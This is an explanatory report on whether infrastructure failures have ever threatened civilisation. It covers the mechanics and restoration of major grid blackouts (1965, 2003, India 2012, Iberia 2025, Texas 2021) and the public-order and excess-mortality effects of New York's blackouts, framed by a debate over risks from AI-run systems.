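# Have failures of large technical systems ever threatened civilisation? Blackouts, software failures and the causes of societal collapse

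## What is the argument, and what would count as a threat to civilisation?

Modern societies depend on large technical systems such as power grids, waterworks, telephone and data networks, railways, and the software that controls them. All of these sometimes break down, and a few breakdowns have been very large. The blackout of August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Before 2000, companies and governments spent about $100 billion on the Y2K bug, a fault in programs that stored only the last two digits of the year. Neither the blackout nor the bug brought down a government. But many societies, including the Western Roman Empire, collapsed long before power grids or computers existed.

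Put together, these facts suggest an argument against fears of technological catastrophe, and lately against fears about artificial intelligence:

1. No large technical failure has ever threatened a civilisation.
2. When societies collapse, the causes are usually political or cultural.
3. Therefore a catastrophic failure of AI-run systems is not a serious fear.

An AI-run system is a technical system in which AI software makes the operating decisions, whether or not a person approves each one.

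### Who argues what

Writers tend to defend one part of this argument at a time. The claim about the record is stated most clearly in the debate over cyberattacks. Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, grants for the sake of argument that an attacker could knock out critical infrastructure on a massive scale, but finds no empirical support for the idea that social or economic collapse would follow. He draws on blackouts, the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hurricane Katrina and the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Mass panic was rare in the bombed cities, and Britain, Germany and Italy even raised their electricity output during the war. Lawson (2020), in *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States*, makes the same case, noting that no cyberattack had come close to the effects that people feared.

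Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, makes a similar argument about blackouts and riots. He compares the 2003 blackout, Hurricane Ida in Louisiana in 2021 and the Russian cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in 2015, and finds no civil unrest after any of them. Ida is the strongest evidence of the three, because it left more than a million households without power for over a week in late-summer heat, and more than 80 people died from the storm and its after-effects.

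Lawson and Johansmeyer both test something narrower than the premise. Lawson's cases mostly show how people behave when services stop (they help their neighbours and direct traffic), and Johansmeyer judges severity by unrest, but an orderly population can still run out of drinking water.

Others also defend this conclusion about AI. James A. Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that AI is the latest in a series of panics, all of which proved wrong, and that nuclear weapons are the only technology yet built that could cause an existential catastrophe. He had argued similarly about computer attacks in *Assessing the Risk of Cyber-terrorism, Cyber-war and other Cyber-threats* (2002), which treated power cuts and water system failures as routine events that do not affect national security. The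 psychologist Steven Pinker, in a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, counts annihilation by AI among the threats that strike him as a new version of the Y2K bug. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay in the magazine Palladium, places AI at the end of a long line of predicted catastrophes that includes aerial bombing, nuclear winter and overpopulation, but concedes that each prediction rests on its own reasoning and must be evaluated separately. That is a large concession, because a list of false alarms is evidence about how reliable the people who raise alarms are, and only weak evidence about whether a particular machine is dangerous.

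Pinker and Lewis are also answering a different fear from the one in the argument above. Theirs is the fear that an AI will kill everyone, either intentionally or as a side effect of pursuing some goal. Blackouts are evidence mainly about AI-run systems that stop working, and much less about systems that work but do harm. The columnist Peggy Noonan passes on an acquaintance's theory that reverses the Y2K comparison: the world's computers survived the date change and have since caused havoc in social, cultural and political life.

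The three-step argument is a composite, and Pinker accepts its conclusion but not its premise about causes. He follows the physicist David Deutsch, who attributes the destruction of past civilisations to a lack of knowledge and argues that better farming, medicine or weapons could have saved them.

### Failure and collapse

An infrastructure failure occurs when a technical system stops working and people lose the service it supplies, such as electricity, water or communications. Such failures become large in two ways.

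In a cascading failure, the loss of one part overloads or disables others, so the damage spreads. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how an ice storm in southern China in 2008 caused widespread power failure, which disrupted the water supply, railways, medical services and supply chains. About 5.8 million people were stuck in railway stations at the peak of the Spring Festival travel season. Food ran short and prices rose in 11 provinces.

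A common-mode failure is the simultaneous failure of many separate systems because they share a component, a program or a fault. Unlike in a cascade, one failure doesn't have to cause the next. If a thousand waterworks run the same control software and the software has a bug that appears on a certain date, all of them can stop that day even though no pipe or wire connects them. Engineers can halt a cascade by cutting the connections along which it travels, but this doesn't remove a fault that every system already contains.

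Collapse is harder to define. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of socio-political complexity, where "rapid" means within a few decades. According to *Theories and Models*, a chapter by Sabin Roman, complexity usually includes social ranks, specialised occupations, central control, enforced rules, investment in monuments and art, and the flow of information between people and groups. A society collapses in this sense when it loses much of that structure, no matter how many of its people survive.

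Jared Diamond adds population in his book *Collapse* (2005), where he defines a collapse as a steep and long-lasting fall, across a wide region, in "population size and/or political/economic/social complexity". A plague that killed a third of a country's people but left its courts, taxes and markets running could therefore be a collapse by Diamond's definition, though not by Tainter's. This report follows Tainter and uses societal collapse to mean a rapid, lasting and large loss of a society's political and economic complexity. A fall in population often accompanies that loss but is not required.

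The choice of definition can bias the argument before any case is examined. When Tainter calls collapse "a political process", he is describing what falls apart, so the phrase doesn't show that collapses have political causes. A drought can also destroy a political order. A definition can also be too strict to be useful. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt held that if collapse means the complete end of a political system, it has never happened. Under that definition, no technical failure, invasion or famine has ever caused a collapse.

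### Five levels of harm

To judge whether a failure threatened civilisation, we need to know how high it reached on a scale of harm. The thresholds on this scale are conventions for sorting real events, and an event near a threshold could reasonably go on either side. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected for the same place and season.

| Level | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disruption | A service stops for up to two weeks; fewer than 100 excess deaths; the government works as usual | Ukraine's grid after the cyberattack of 2015 |
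| 2. Disaster | At least 100 excess deaths, or a whole region without a basic service for more than two weeks; the government still governs | Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, 2017 |
| 3. State failure | The government cannot keep order or provide basic services in most of its territory for six months or more | Somalia after 1991 |
| 4. Collapse of one society | Within a few decades the society loses most of its central institutions, specialised trades and long-distance exchange, and does not regain them for at least a generation | The Western Roman Empire |
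| 5. Collapse of civilisation worldwide | Societies that hold most of the world's people collapse within the same few decades, and none remains strong enough to rebuild the others | None |

The test for a disaster is stricter than the usual definition, which Johansmeyer quotes from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. That definition covers serious disruption "at any scale" that leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. Almost every big blackout meets it, so it doesn't distinguish a brief disruption from a prolonged one.

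A high death toll alone does not raise an event's level on the scale. According to Palladium, the Second World War killed about seven per cent of Europe's population, and close to forty per cent in the worst-hit regions. Several states failed or vanished during the war. Yet Europe's cities, industries and governments were working again within years, so the continent as a whole did not reach level 4. The levels are also not a simple measure of misery. An essay in Aeon points out that collapse has sometimes benefited a state's subjects by giving them a chance to restart decaying institutions.

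A threat to civilisation, then, means a real prospect of level 4 or 5. Almost everything people call a catastrophic infrastructure failure is at level 1 or 2, and the dispute is over whether anything could make such a failure escalate to a higher level.

### Restoration time and reserve time

How bad an outage gets depends on how long the failed service takes to restore (restoration time) and how long people can manage on stocks, backup supplies and substitutes before many begin to die (reserve time). An outage becomes catastrophic when restoration time exceeds reserve time.

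When the grid fails, a hospital with three days of generator fuel can get through a two-day outage by burning diesel and postponing some operations. If the outage lasts five days and no fuel arrives, the hospital spends the last two days without ventilators, dialysis machines or refrigerated blood. The harm is not proportional to the length of the outage, because it stays small for three days and then jumps when the fuel runs out.

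Neither clock is fixed. Staff can stretch the fuel by shutting down half the building, and a tanker that brings a day's fuel every day extends the reserve for as long as deliveries continue. The two patterns of failure make it harder to hold out. In a cascade, the outage that drains the tank may also stop the pumps at the fuel depot and the telephones the hospital uses to order more. Yang and colleagues note that hospitals may have to cut services or close when they lose power, drinking water or communications, so another reserve may run out before the fuel does. In a common-mode failure, neighbouring hospitals can't help. If every hospital in the country has lost power and each holds three days of fuel, they all run out at about the same time and none can take another's patients.

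Outages longer than that hospital's three days are rare, but they do happen. Johansmeyer cites a count of 34 major blackouts worldwide between 1965 and 2015 that lasted more than 100 hours, most of them caused by natural disasters. He takes the number, fewer than one a year, as a sign of how unusual long outages are. But 100 hours is a little over four days, so all 34 would have outlasted the hospital's tank. After the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, parts of the affected region had no power for two months, and a month after Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico had regained less than a fifth of its electricity.

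None of these places went through a societal collapse, most likely because they could draw on reserves from outside. Johansmeyer observes that after natural disasters unaffected regions mobilise aid and recovery begins quickly. Here, fuel, water, food and repair crews came from parts of the country or the world that still had power, which made local reserves last longer. These cases are reassuring about failures that leave large areas working, but they provide little evidence about more widespread ones.

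### "Nearly caused" and "could have caused"

In the argument, "threatened" can mean that a technical failure nearly caused a collapse or that it could have caused one. People easily confuse the two meanings, and the historical record leads to a different answer for each.

Whether a failure nearly caused a collapse is a historical question. Answering it means looking for a blackout or software fault after which a government lost, or nearly lost, control of its territory. None of the cases that Lawson and Johansmeyer gather comes close to that.

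The outcome of a system failure cannot by itself show what the failure could have caused if something had gone differently. In April 2022 a cyberattack on Ukraine's grid failed. According to Johansmeyer, it was meant to cut off power to 2 million people and used malware designed to hinder the restoration of service. He doubts that even a successful attack would have kept the power off for a week. He may well be right, but he bases this on a comparison with other outages, because the failed attack left no restoration time to measure.

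Johansmeyer distrusts this way of reasoning. He writes that events that could have been worse could also have been milder, and that alarmed accounts rarely mention this. An earlier case supports him. Between the world wars, air-power theorists held that bombing would paralyse industrial cities. Lawson recounts that when New York went through several blackouts in the 1930s without serious social disruption, they replied that a deliberate attack would have had a different result. They also argued that a system could still fail even if it never had. That is true, but nothing that happened in peacetime could have counted against a theory defended in this way. When the bombing came, it did not cause the paralysis they had predicted.

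So a claim that some failure could have ended in collapse needs a mechanism and some numbers to be credible. The two clocks provide both. For any past outage, we can ask how much fuel, clean water and food remained when service returned, and how much more was on its way. Two blackouts with the same death toll may differ greatly on that measure if one ended with weeks of supplies left and the other with hours.

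## How does a power grid collapse, and how is it brought back?

How long a blackout lasts depends mostly on the state of the equipment when the power goes off. Engineers can simply restart lines and power plants that are intact, but they first have to rebuild any equipment that is burnt out or lying on the ground. Most of the large cascading failures left the equipment intact because of the way engineers protect a grid.

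### What keeps a grid running

A large grid can store only a little of the electricity it carries, so power plants have to generate it almost exactly when people use it. The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Grids mostly carry alternating current, which changes direction and back again 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 times a second in Europe and India. The large generators on a grid all turn in step with this current. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the extra energy comes from the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When customers draw less, the frequency rises.

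According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), large swings in frequency make turbines vibrate, which can damage their blades. If the frequency drops very low, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers, a step called load shedding, so that the rest of the grid survives.

Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. It depends on reactive power, the energy that builds up the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines but does no useful work itself. With too little reactive power, the voltage sinks and eventually collapses, and with too much, it rises until electricity arcs through the insulation. Heavily loaded lines consume reactive power and lightly loaded ones produce it, which mattered a great deal in Spain's blackout.

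Protective relays guard grid equipment against damage. A relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading passes a preset limit. Engineers then say the line or generator has tripped. The relay protects only that line or generator, and disconnects it even if the loss makes conditions worse on the rest of the grid.

### Three lines and a city

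Suppose three identical lines carry 240 megawatts (MW) from a power plant to a city, 80 MW each, and a relay on each line opens the breaker when the flow passes 100 MW. A falling branch knocks out one line, and the other two immediately carry 120 MW each. When the relay on one of them opens its breaker, the last line has to carry all 240 MW, so it trips too. The city goes dark although only one line had a fault. The plant now has nowhere to send its power, so its turbines speed up and its own relays shut it down.

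If the city had needed only 180 MW, the loss of one line would have left 90 MW on each of the other two, below their 100 MW limit, and the city would have kept its power. Under the N-1 criterion, operators must run the grid so that the loss of any single line or generator overloads nothing else. For *n* equal lines with a limit of *L* each, the most they can send is (*n* − 1) × *L*, which here is 200 MW.

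After the grid loses a line, the safe limit falls to 100 MW, so a flow of 180 MW is no longer safe even though nothing has overloaded. In 2003 the rules of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) gave operators 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could survive another loss. They could do that by repairing the line, generating more power inside the city or cutting off some customers.

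### 1965: a relay with the wrong setting

The blackout of 9 November 1965 followed this pattern on five parallel lines from the Sir Adam Beck hydroelectric plant, near Niagara Falls, to Toronto. A.D. Little's *SPS Effects On Electric Industry* (1977) traces the start to a backup relay on one of the lines, which engineers had set in 1963 to trip at 375 MW, well below what the line could carry.

At 5:16 pm on a cold evening, with demand rising, the flow passed that setting and the relay opened the line. The power shifted at once to the other lines, which overloaded and tripped (Radio Canada International, 2016). Time reported that within three seconds 1,600 MW was surging out of control across 80,000 square miles of Canada and the north-eastern United States. By the usual figures, the blackout left about 30 million people without power for up to 13 hours.

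Accounts differ on what pushed the flow over the limit. Radio Canada International attributes it to a small surge from a plant on the American side, while Time describes a technician in Toronto raising the voltage, through no fault of his own. The difference hardly matters, because a line running so close to its relay's setting will trip at the next small increase in flow, whatever the cause.

The Federal Power Commission, the American regulator, reported to President Lyndon Johnson within a month of the blackout. In a statement republished by The American Presidency Project, Johnson called for work to continue until widespread failures were "not only improbable but impossible". The industry founded NERC in response in 1968, but its rules were voluntary.

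### 2003: a slow afternoon and six fast minutes

The blackout of 14 August 2003 developed slowly at first. According to the Task Force's timeline, conditions began to deteriorate at 12:15, and computers at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, started to fail at 14:14. The alarm software that should have warned operators of problems on their lines was among the systems that failed.

FirstEnergy lost three major 345-kilovolt (kV) lines in under an hour, starting just after 15:05. Current heats a line, and a hot line stretches and sags. These lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had not cut back far enough, causing short circuits, so relays switched the lines off. Each loss put more current on the remaining lines, and at 15:39 the smaller 138-kV lines in the area began to fail too.

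Another 345-kV line, Sammis-Star, tripped at 16:05:57. After that, the cascade moved too fast for anyone to stop. By 16:10:45 the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:12 the affected region had broken into several electrical islands, areas cut off from one another, each with too much or too little generation.

An hour passed between the loss of the first big line and the loss of Sammis-Star. NERC's rules allowed half that time for making the grid safe again. Operators could have used the hour to cut off some customers around Cleveland and Akron, but without alarms they didn't understand the state of their own grid. The regional coordinators who should have backed them up lacked good diagnostic tools. The Task Force concluded that the blackout "could have been prevented" and put mandatory reliability rules at the top of its 46 recommendations.

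Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. But the area that failed accounted for about a tenth of the eastern grid's load, and the two other large North American grids, in the west and in Texas, were unaffected.

### India, 2012: the same grid fails twice

India's blackouts of 30 and 31 July 2012 affected far more people, over 600 million in 21 states according to Power Line's *Grid Shock of 2012* (2012). The monsoon had failed, so farmers in the north were using more electricity than usual. India Environment Portal's *Grid indiscipline main cause of collapse*, which reprints parts of the grid operator's preliminary report, describes a large gap between supply and demand in the region.

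The north had to fill that gap with power from other regions. According to *India Faces up to Its Failing Grid* (2013), the official enquiry found that several of the connecting lines were already out of service and that northern utilities were drawing more than their share. It found that the collapse came when one heavily loaded link failed, as in the three-line example.

India had a warning before its blackouts of July 2012. The state auditor, in CAG's *Report No. 18 of 2014* (2014), notes a near miss on 29 July. The northern grid collapsed the following night. Engineers restored it, but the next day it collapsed again, along with the eastern and north-eastern grids. The quick restart suggests the equipment was sound, but it also restored the conditions that had caused the first collapse. The southern grid, which met a demand of about 30,000 MW, was not synchronised with the others, and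 the collapse did not spread to it.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: too much voltage

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in about 90 seconds. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concluded in March 2026 that this was the first European blackout in which rising voltage made one generator after another disconnect.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's 472-page report, begins half an hour earlier. Twice after noon, power started to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings by cutting exports and switching extra lines back on. Both steps reduced the load on each line, which raised the voltage. It stayed within Spain's permitted range, but that range was unusually wide. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV on 400-kV lines, while operators elsewhere in Europe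 keep them between 380 and 420 kV. Generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so power plants could switch themselves off once the voltage rose slightly above the legal limit.

The last stage began at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, followed within two seconds by a further 928 MW in several provinces. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and brought other generators closer to their limits. At 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Within two seconds, its alternating-current links to France had opened.

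ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's press briefing, identifies several causes. Rules tied the reactive power of Spanish wind and solar plants to their output, so it did not adjust when the voltage changed. Some conventional plants gave less voltage support than the rules required. Operators had to switch shunt reactors (devices that absorb reactive power) by hand, and only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected when the voltage began its final rise. Some generators also tripped at lower voltages than they should have.

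The rules for renewable plants and the plants' protection settings were part of the problem. Many people instead blamed renewable energy itself, or the shortage of heavy spinning machines that help to steady the frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a review by British energy researchers, rejects both explanations. The panel's simulations support the review on the second, because the peninsula fell out of step even with more spinning mass.

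Load shedding worked as designed but did not help. It is meant to correct a shortage of power, which lowers the frequency, but here the frequency fell only after high voltage had already tripped the generators. The voltage violation was also too short to count under the reporting rules. According to ENTSO-E's *Final Report on the Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the official scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds.

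### How a black start works

Restarting a dead grid is hard because most power plants need electricity to start. They use it for pumps, fans, controls and fuel handling. According to HSToday, a plant normally gets this power from its own generators, or from the grid when they are off. In a wide blackout, neither source is available.

A black start therefore begins at one of the few plants that can start without outside electricity. The process, much as the U.S. Department of Energy (2019) describes it, goes like this:

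1. A self-starting power source at the plant, such as a diesel generator, supplies the controls, safety equipment and cooling.
2. Staff start a turbine and bring it up to speed, and then bring the plant's other generators into operation.
3. The plant sends power through its transformer into a nearby stretch of line.
4. Grid operators switch lines to make a path from this plant to a larger one that cannot start alone. Engineers call this a cranking path.
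5. The larger plant uses the power to start its own equipment, and then helps to start others.
6. Operators reconnect customers in blocks, and join the separate islands once their frequencies match.

The last step is delicate because reconnecting too much load at once can shut a small island down again. If operators reconnect a suburb that draws 20 MW to an island with one 100 MW generator, demand jumps by a fifth of the generator's capacity. The frequency may fall so far that the generator trips, and the operators then have to start again. On a 60,000 MW grid, the same suburb would make no noticeable difference.

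Operators can skip much of this if a neighbouring grid still has power. After the 2011 outage in Arizona and southern California, every affected company could draw power from its own system or a neighbour's. None of them needed its black-start plan, according to training material from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States.

Spain and Portugal used both methods. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Spain first drew power from France and Morocco and then added black-start plants, while Portugal began with black starts at two plants and later got help from Spain. Several Spanish black-start attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring areas. Telephone systems failed at some power plants and local network companies, and small solar plants without remote control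 upset the balance of the islands. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 04:00, after roughly 15 and a half hours. According to UKERC, the last supplies returned after around 17 hours.

### Why most cascades end within days

Relays both spread these blackouts and kept them short. They can turn one fault into a regional blackout by disconnecting equipment that could have kept running a little longer, as in 1965, when the relay disconnected a line that could have carried more power. But they also disconnect equipment before heat, vibration or high voltage destroys it. After a cascade, most of the grid is therefore switched off but undamaged, and restoring it mainly means switching it back on in the right order.

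Natural disasters caused most of the outages of more than 100 hours in the count that Johansmeyer cites. A relay that cuts the current in a line doesn't protect the line from hurricane winds. After Hurricane Maria, crews in Puerto Rico had to rebuild much of the network before they could restart it, and the work took months. An event that destroyed many large transformers at once would be worse.

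A quick recovery also depends on power from outside the blackout. In 2003, nine-tenths of the eastern grid's load was outside the affected area. In 2025, Spain could draw power from France because, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* points out, the rest of Europe had disconnected itself automatically and safely. The breakers that cut the peninsula off during the collapse kept the neighbouring grid running, so it could supply power for the restart. A grid that failed as a whole, with no strong neighbour and with its power plants already in trouble, would have no such supply.

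### Texas, February 2021

Texas came close to that situation in February 2021. Its grid serves most of the state and has only a few small direct-current links to its neighbours. Many power plants failed during a severe winter storm. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable, equal to nearly half of the grid's record winter demand, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a report by the federal energy regulator, FERC, and NERC.

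In the early hours of 15 February the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. The grid could spend only nine minutes below that level before a statewide blackout became imminent, Community Impact (2021) reported from a briefing by Bill Magness, head of the grid operator ERCOT. ERCOT had already cut off 2,000 MW of demand. It ordered another 3,000 MW off, but the frequency recovered for only a few seconds before dipping again. Further cuts raised it above 59.4 Hz with 4 minutes and 37 seconds left.

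The cuts eventually reached 20,000 MW. Over 4.5 million Texans went without electricity, some for four days (American City & County, *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*). These controlled outages themselves killed people, but they prevented a total collapse. ERCOT (2021) told Congress that the system could have blacked out that morning if operators had not cut so much demand.

Magness said that a black start could have taken weeks. This is much less certain than the claim that the grid was minutes from collapse, which rests on a known nine-minute limit and instrument recordings of the frequency. Nobody has ever had to restart the whole Texas grid in a freeze, and Magness was defending unpopular power cuts, which gave him a reason to stress how bad the alternative would have been.

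Independent evidence suggests that the restart would have gone badly, though. The Austin television station KVUE found in the federal report that 23 of ERCOT's 28 black-start units had an outage, a loss of output or a failed start at some point during the storm. They may not all have had trouble at the same time, so more than five might have been available on the morning of 15 February. But the cold that had stopped ordinary power plants would also have hampered a restart, and Texas could not have drawn much power from its neighbours the way Spain did when its own black starts failed. The energy researcher Joshua Rhodes told KVUE that a sudden collapse would probably have caused some damage that engineers would discover only when they tried to restart the grid, and that repairs could take weeks or months if a new transformer had to come from Asia.

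A restart would therefore plausibly have taken much longer than the roughly 16 hours Spain needed, but "weeks" is an expert's judgement that nobody has tested. Even a one-week blackout would have lasted longer than the three days of generator fuel at the hospital in the earlier example. To keep its generators running, the hospital would have needed tankers to bring fuel from states that still had power, on roads that the same storm had covered in ice.

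## What did the great blackouts do to the people in them?

New York City lost power in 1965, 1977 and 2003. In 1965 and 2003 most people waited, walked home and helped their neighbours. In 1977 crowds looted shops and set fires across the poorer parts of the city. All three outages lasted between about half a day and a little over a day, so their length can't explain much of the difference.

### Three blackouts in one city

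The 1965 blackout began during the evening rush hour on a cool November day. It stranded some 600,000 people in subway trains, and police and firefighters had guided 90 per cent of them out by midnight, according to EBSCO's *Power Failure Blacks Out New York City and the Northeast*. *‘65 Was Cool but ’77 Was Boiling* (Los Angeles Times, 2003) describes volunteers directing traffic and neighbours sharing candles. Crime fell that night, according to *The Cost of an Urban Blackout* (Congressional Research Service, 1978).

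The second blackout began at about 9:36 pm on 13 July 1977, during a heat wave, after lightning struck power lines north of the city. It lasted 25 hours. *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout* (Corwin and Miles, 1978), a study for the Department of Energy, is the fullest account and lists 1,809 incidents of looting and vandalism and 1,037 fires, 60 of them major. On a normal day the city had about 350 fires. Two civilians died, and 436 police officers were injured.

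Other counts differ. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Infamous New York power outage* reports 1,600 looted stores. The Congressional Research Service reports that 18,000 merchants suffered losses, which is about ten times the other figures and probably an error. Corwin and Miles give 2,931 arrests and the Congressional Research Service gives 3,776, compared with roughly 600 on an ordinary day.

Corwin and Miles put the total cost at more than $350 million, nearly half of it from looting and arson. But the city recovered quickly. The Congressional Research Service estimated that businesses made up about 91 per cent of the day's lost output within days, and the monthly index of the city's business activity showed no visible dip.

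In August 2003 the power failed at about 4:10 pm and did not return to the whole city until the following evening. In *When the Lights Went Out*, an essay in The MIT Press Reader, the historian David Nye describes crowds who at first feared a terrorist attack and then held street parties.

| | 1965 | 1977 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Evening rush hour | About 9:36 pm | About 4:10 pm |
| Length in the city | About 13 hours | About 25 hours | A little over a day |
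| Weather | Cool | Heat wave | Hot |
| Public order | Calm; crime fell | Widespread looting and arson | Calm |

### Why was 1977 different?

One explanation for the looting is economic. New York had run short of money in the 1970s and cut services in many low-income neighbourhoods. The state's index of business activity for the city was 96 in July 1977, down from 100 ten years earlier, while upstate New York had reached 119. In *Blackout Illuminates Problems in City's Neighborhoods* (City Limits, 1977), community leaders in East Harlem said that life was harder than in 1965. They deplored the looting but found the instinct behind it understandable.

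Heat and darkness may have made things worse in 1977, but they weren't enough to cause a riot. On a hot night with no air conditioning, more people are out on the street, and the darkness makes it harder to see who is breaking a window. But the 2003 blackout also came in hot weather, with August temperatures above 90°F (32°C), and the city stayed calm after dark.

The time of day fits the record better. In 1965 and 2003 the power failed while many shopkeepers were still in their shops. In 1977 it failed at 9:36 pm, when most would have locked up and gone home. Nye attributes the calm of 2003 partly to the merchants' presence, along with better policing, fear of terrorism and the city's return to prosperity. By 2003 more than 200,000 people owned inexpensive new or renovated apartments in areas that had rioted in 1977, and he thinks people whose homes are gaining value are unlikely to burn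 down their neighbourhood.

The effect of policing is harder to assess. According to *Saturday, July 16, 1977* (1977), a news report from that week, officers moved in and made mass arrests, whereas in the riots of 1968 they had mostly tried to cordon off areas. A senior officer said the looting would have been much worse without the new tactics. He may have been right, but nobody can know how the night would have gone under different ones.

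With only three blackouts to compare, anything unique to 1977 could explain the disorder that year, including the fiscal crisis and the late hour. The blackouts also weren't independent, because New Yorkers remembered the earlier ones. Corwin and Miles suggest that memories of 1965 may have contributed to the disorder in 1977. New York had social conflict before the 1965 blackout too, including a major riot in 1964.

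Comparing neighbourhoods within the 1977 blackout gives better evidence, because they lost power through the same fault, at the same hour and in the same heat. Greenwich Village stayed peaceful while crowds smashed shop windows in parts of Harlem, Brooklyn and the South Bronx. Wohlenberg (1982), in *Geography of Civility Revisited*, found that differences in the number of poor residents accounted for half the variation in looted stores between zones of the city. Genevie, Kaplan and colleagues (1987), in *Predictors of Looting in Selected Neighborhoods of New York City*, found more looting where unemployment, crime and distrust of the police were high, and less where neighbours were close-knit.

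These studies strongly suggest that social conditions mattered, but they don't establish how much. Zones with more people tend to have more poor residents, so part of Wohlenberg's result may reflect population size. A link between poor areas and looting also doesn't show who the looters were. Wohlenberg warns that the people arrested were not a representative sample and that the records leaned towards the more settled working class.

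Westchester County, north of the city, lost power in the same failure and had only 20 arrests. It was richer and less crowded, and engineers began restoring its power at about 2 am, so the comparison can't separate the effects of wealth and crowding from the effect of when power returned.

The social explanation therefore accounts well for where looting broke out during one blackout, but less well for why the city had a riot in 1977 and none in 1965.

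### The deaths in a calm blackout

Public order is a poor guide to how many people a blackout kills. New York's health department attributed six deaths, mostly from carbon monoxide poisoning, to the peaceful blackout of 2003. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out: Impact of the August 2003 power outage on mortality in New York, NY*, estimated that it killed about 90 people.

They used the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 to work out how many people would normally have died on 14 and 15 August 2003. Their model treated the number of deaths each day as a Poisson count, a standard way to describe events that occur at random at some average rate, with an allowance for extra day-to-day scatter. In simplified form:

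log(expected deaths) = long-term trend + season + weather + day of the week + *β* × *B*

Here *B* is 1 on the blackout days and 0 on all others. The coefficient *β* captures the change in deaths on those two days that the other terms don't explain, and the blackout multiplies expected deaths by *e^β*. The overall rise of 28 per cent that they found corresponds to a *β* of about 0.25. Ninety extra deaths at that rate imply that about 320 people would have died over the two days without the blackout.

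Anderson and Bell found that accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 28 to 287 per cent) and deaths from disease by 25 per cent (12 to 41 per cent). Disease still caused most of the extra deaths, because far more people die of disease than of accidents. Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage* lists 12 extra deaths from accidents, 38 from cardiovascular disease, 3 from respiratory disease and 37 from other conditions.

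*The power of power* (Simply Statistics, 2012) explains that the official count was so much lower because it included a death only if someone had identified the blackout as its cause. The link is easy to identify when a generator has filled a flat with carbon monoxide. But when a man with heart disease climbs twenty flights of stairs because the lift has stopped, and dies that night, his death certificate will probably record a heart attack. Ambulances were also slower, most pharmacies had closed, and medical equipment at home had no power.

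The risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August. If these people had been so ill that they would have died within the week anyway, deaths should have dropped below normal soon after the blackout. The main weakness of the estimate is that it rests on two days in one city, so *β* would also include the effect of anything else unusual about those days. But the NYC Health Department, in *How power outages affect health*, also found more deaths around smaller outages in July 1999 and July 2006. Corwin and Miles noticed that deaths also rose around the time of the 1977 blackout, particularly among people over 65, although the official toll was two.

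On the scale of harm, a disaster begins at 100 excess deaths. By this estimate, New York alone came close in 2003, and it had only about 8 million of the 50 million people who lost power. So the blackout as a whole probably passed the threshold, though it is usually remembered as an inconvenience.

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) gives the best estimate of deaths from the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Konstantinoudis and Riou trained three models on daily deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024, chose the one that predicted best, and compared its forecast with recorded deaths. Spain had 167 more deaths than expected over three days (95 per cent credible interval 28 to 300), and women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of them. Portugal had no clear excess. Officials had confirmed a total of eight deaths in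 the two countries.

The Spanish figure is less certain than the one for New York. Over the whole week the excess falls to 72, with an interval from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou think some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they would have without the blackout. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis, put the three-day excess at 147, or 4.2 per cent. That excess ranked only twelfth among 162 comparable three-day periods, so swings of that size also happen without a blackout. The mild spring weather may partly explain why the rise was so much smaller than New York's 28 per cent.

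### Panic and mutual help

Sociologists who study disasters, among them Enrico Quarantelli and Kathleen Tierney, have long held that mass panic is rare and mutual help is common. By panic they mean headlong flight in which people stop caring about anyone else, which is narrower than fear. The evidence includes the bombed cities that Lawson describes and the New York blackouts. In 1965 hundreds of thousands of passengers walked out through dark tunnels. Even in 1977, emergency lifts brought restaurant guests down from the top of the World Trade Center in groups of 25 to 30, and the building was empty by 1:30 am.

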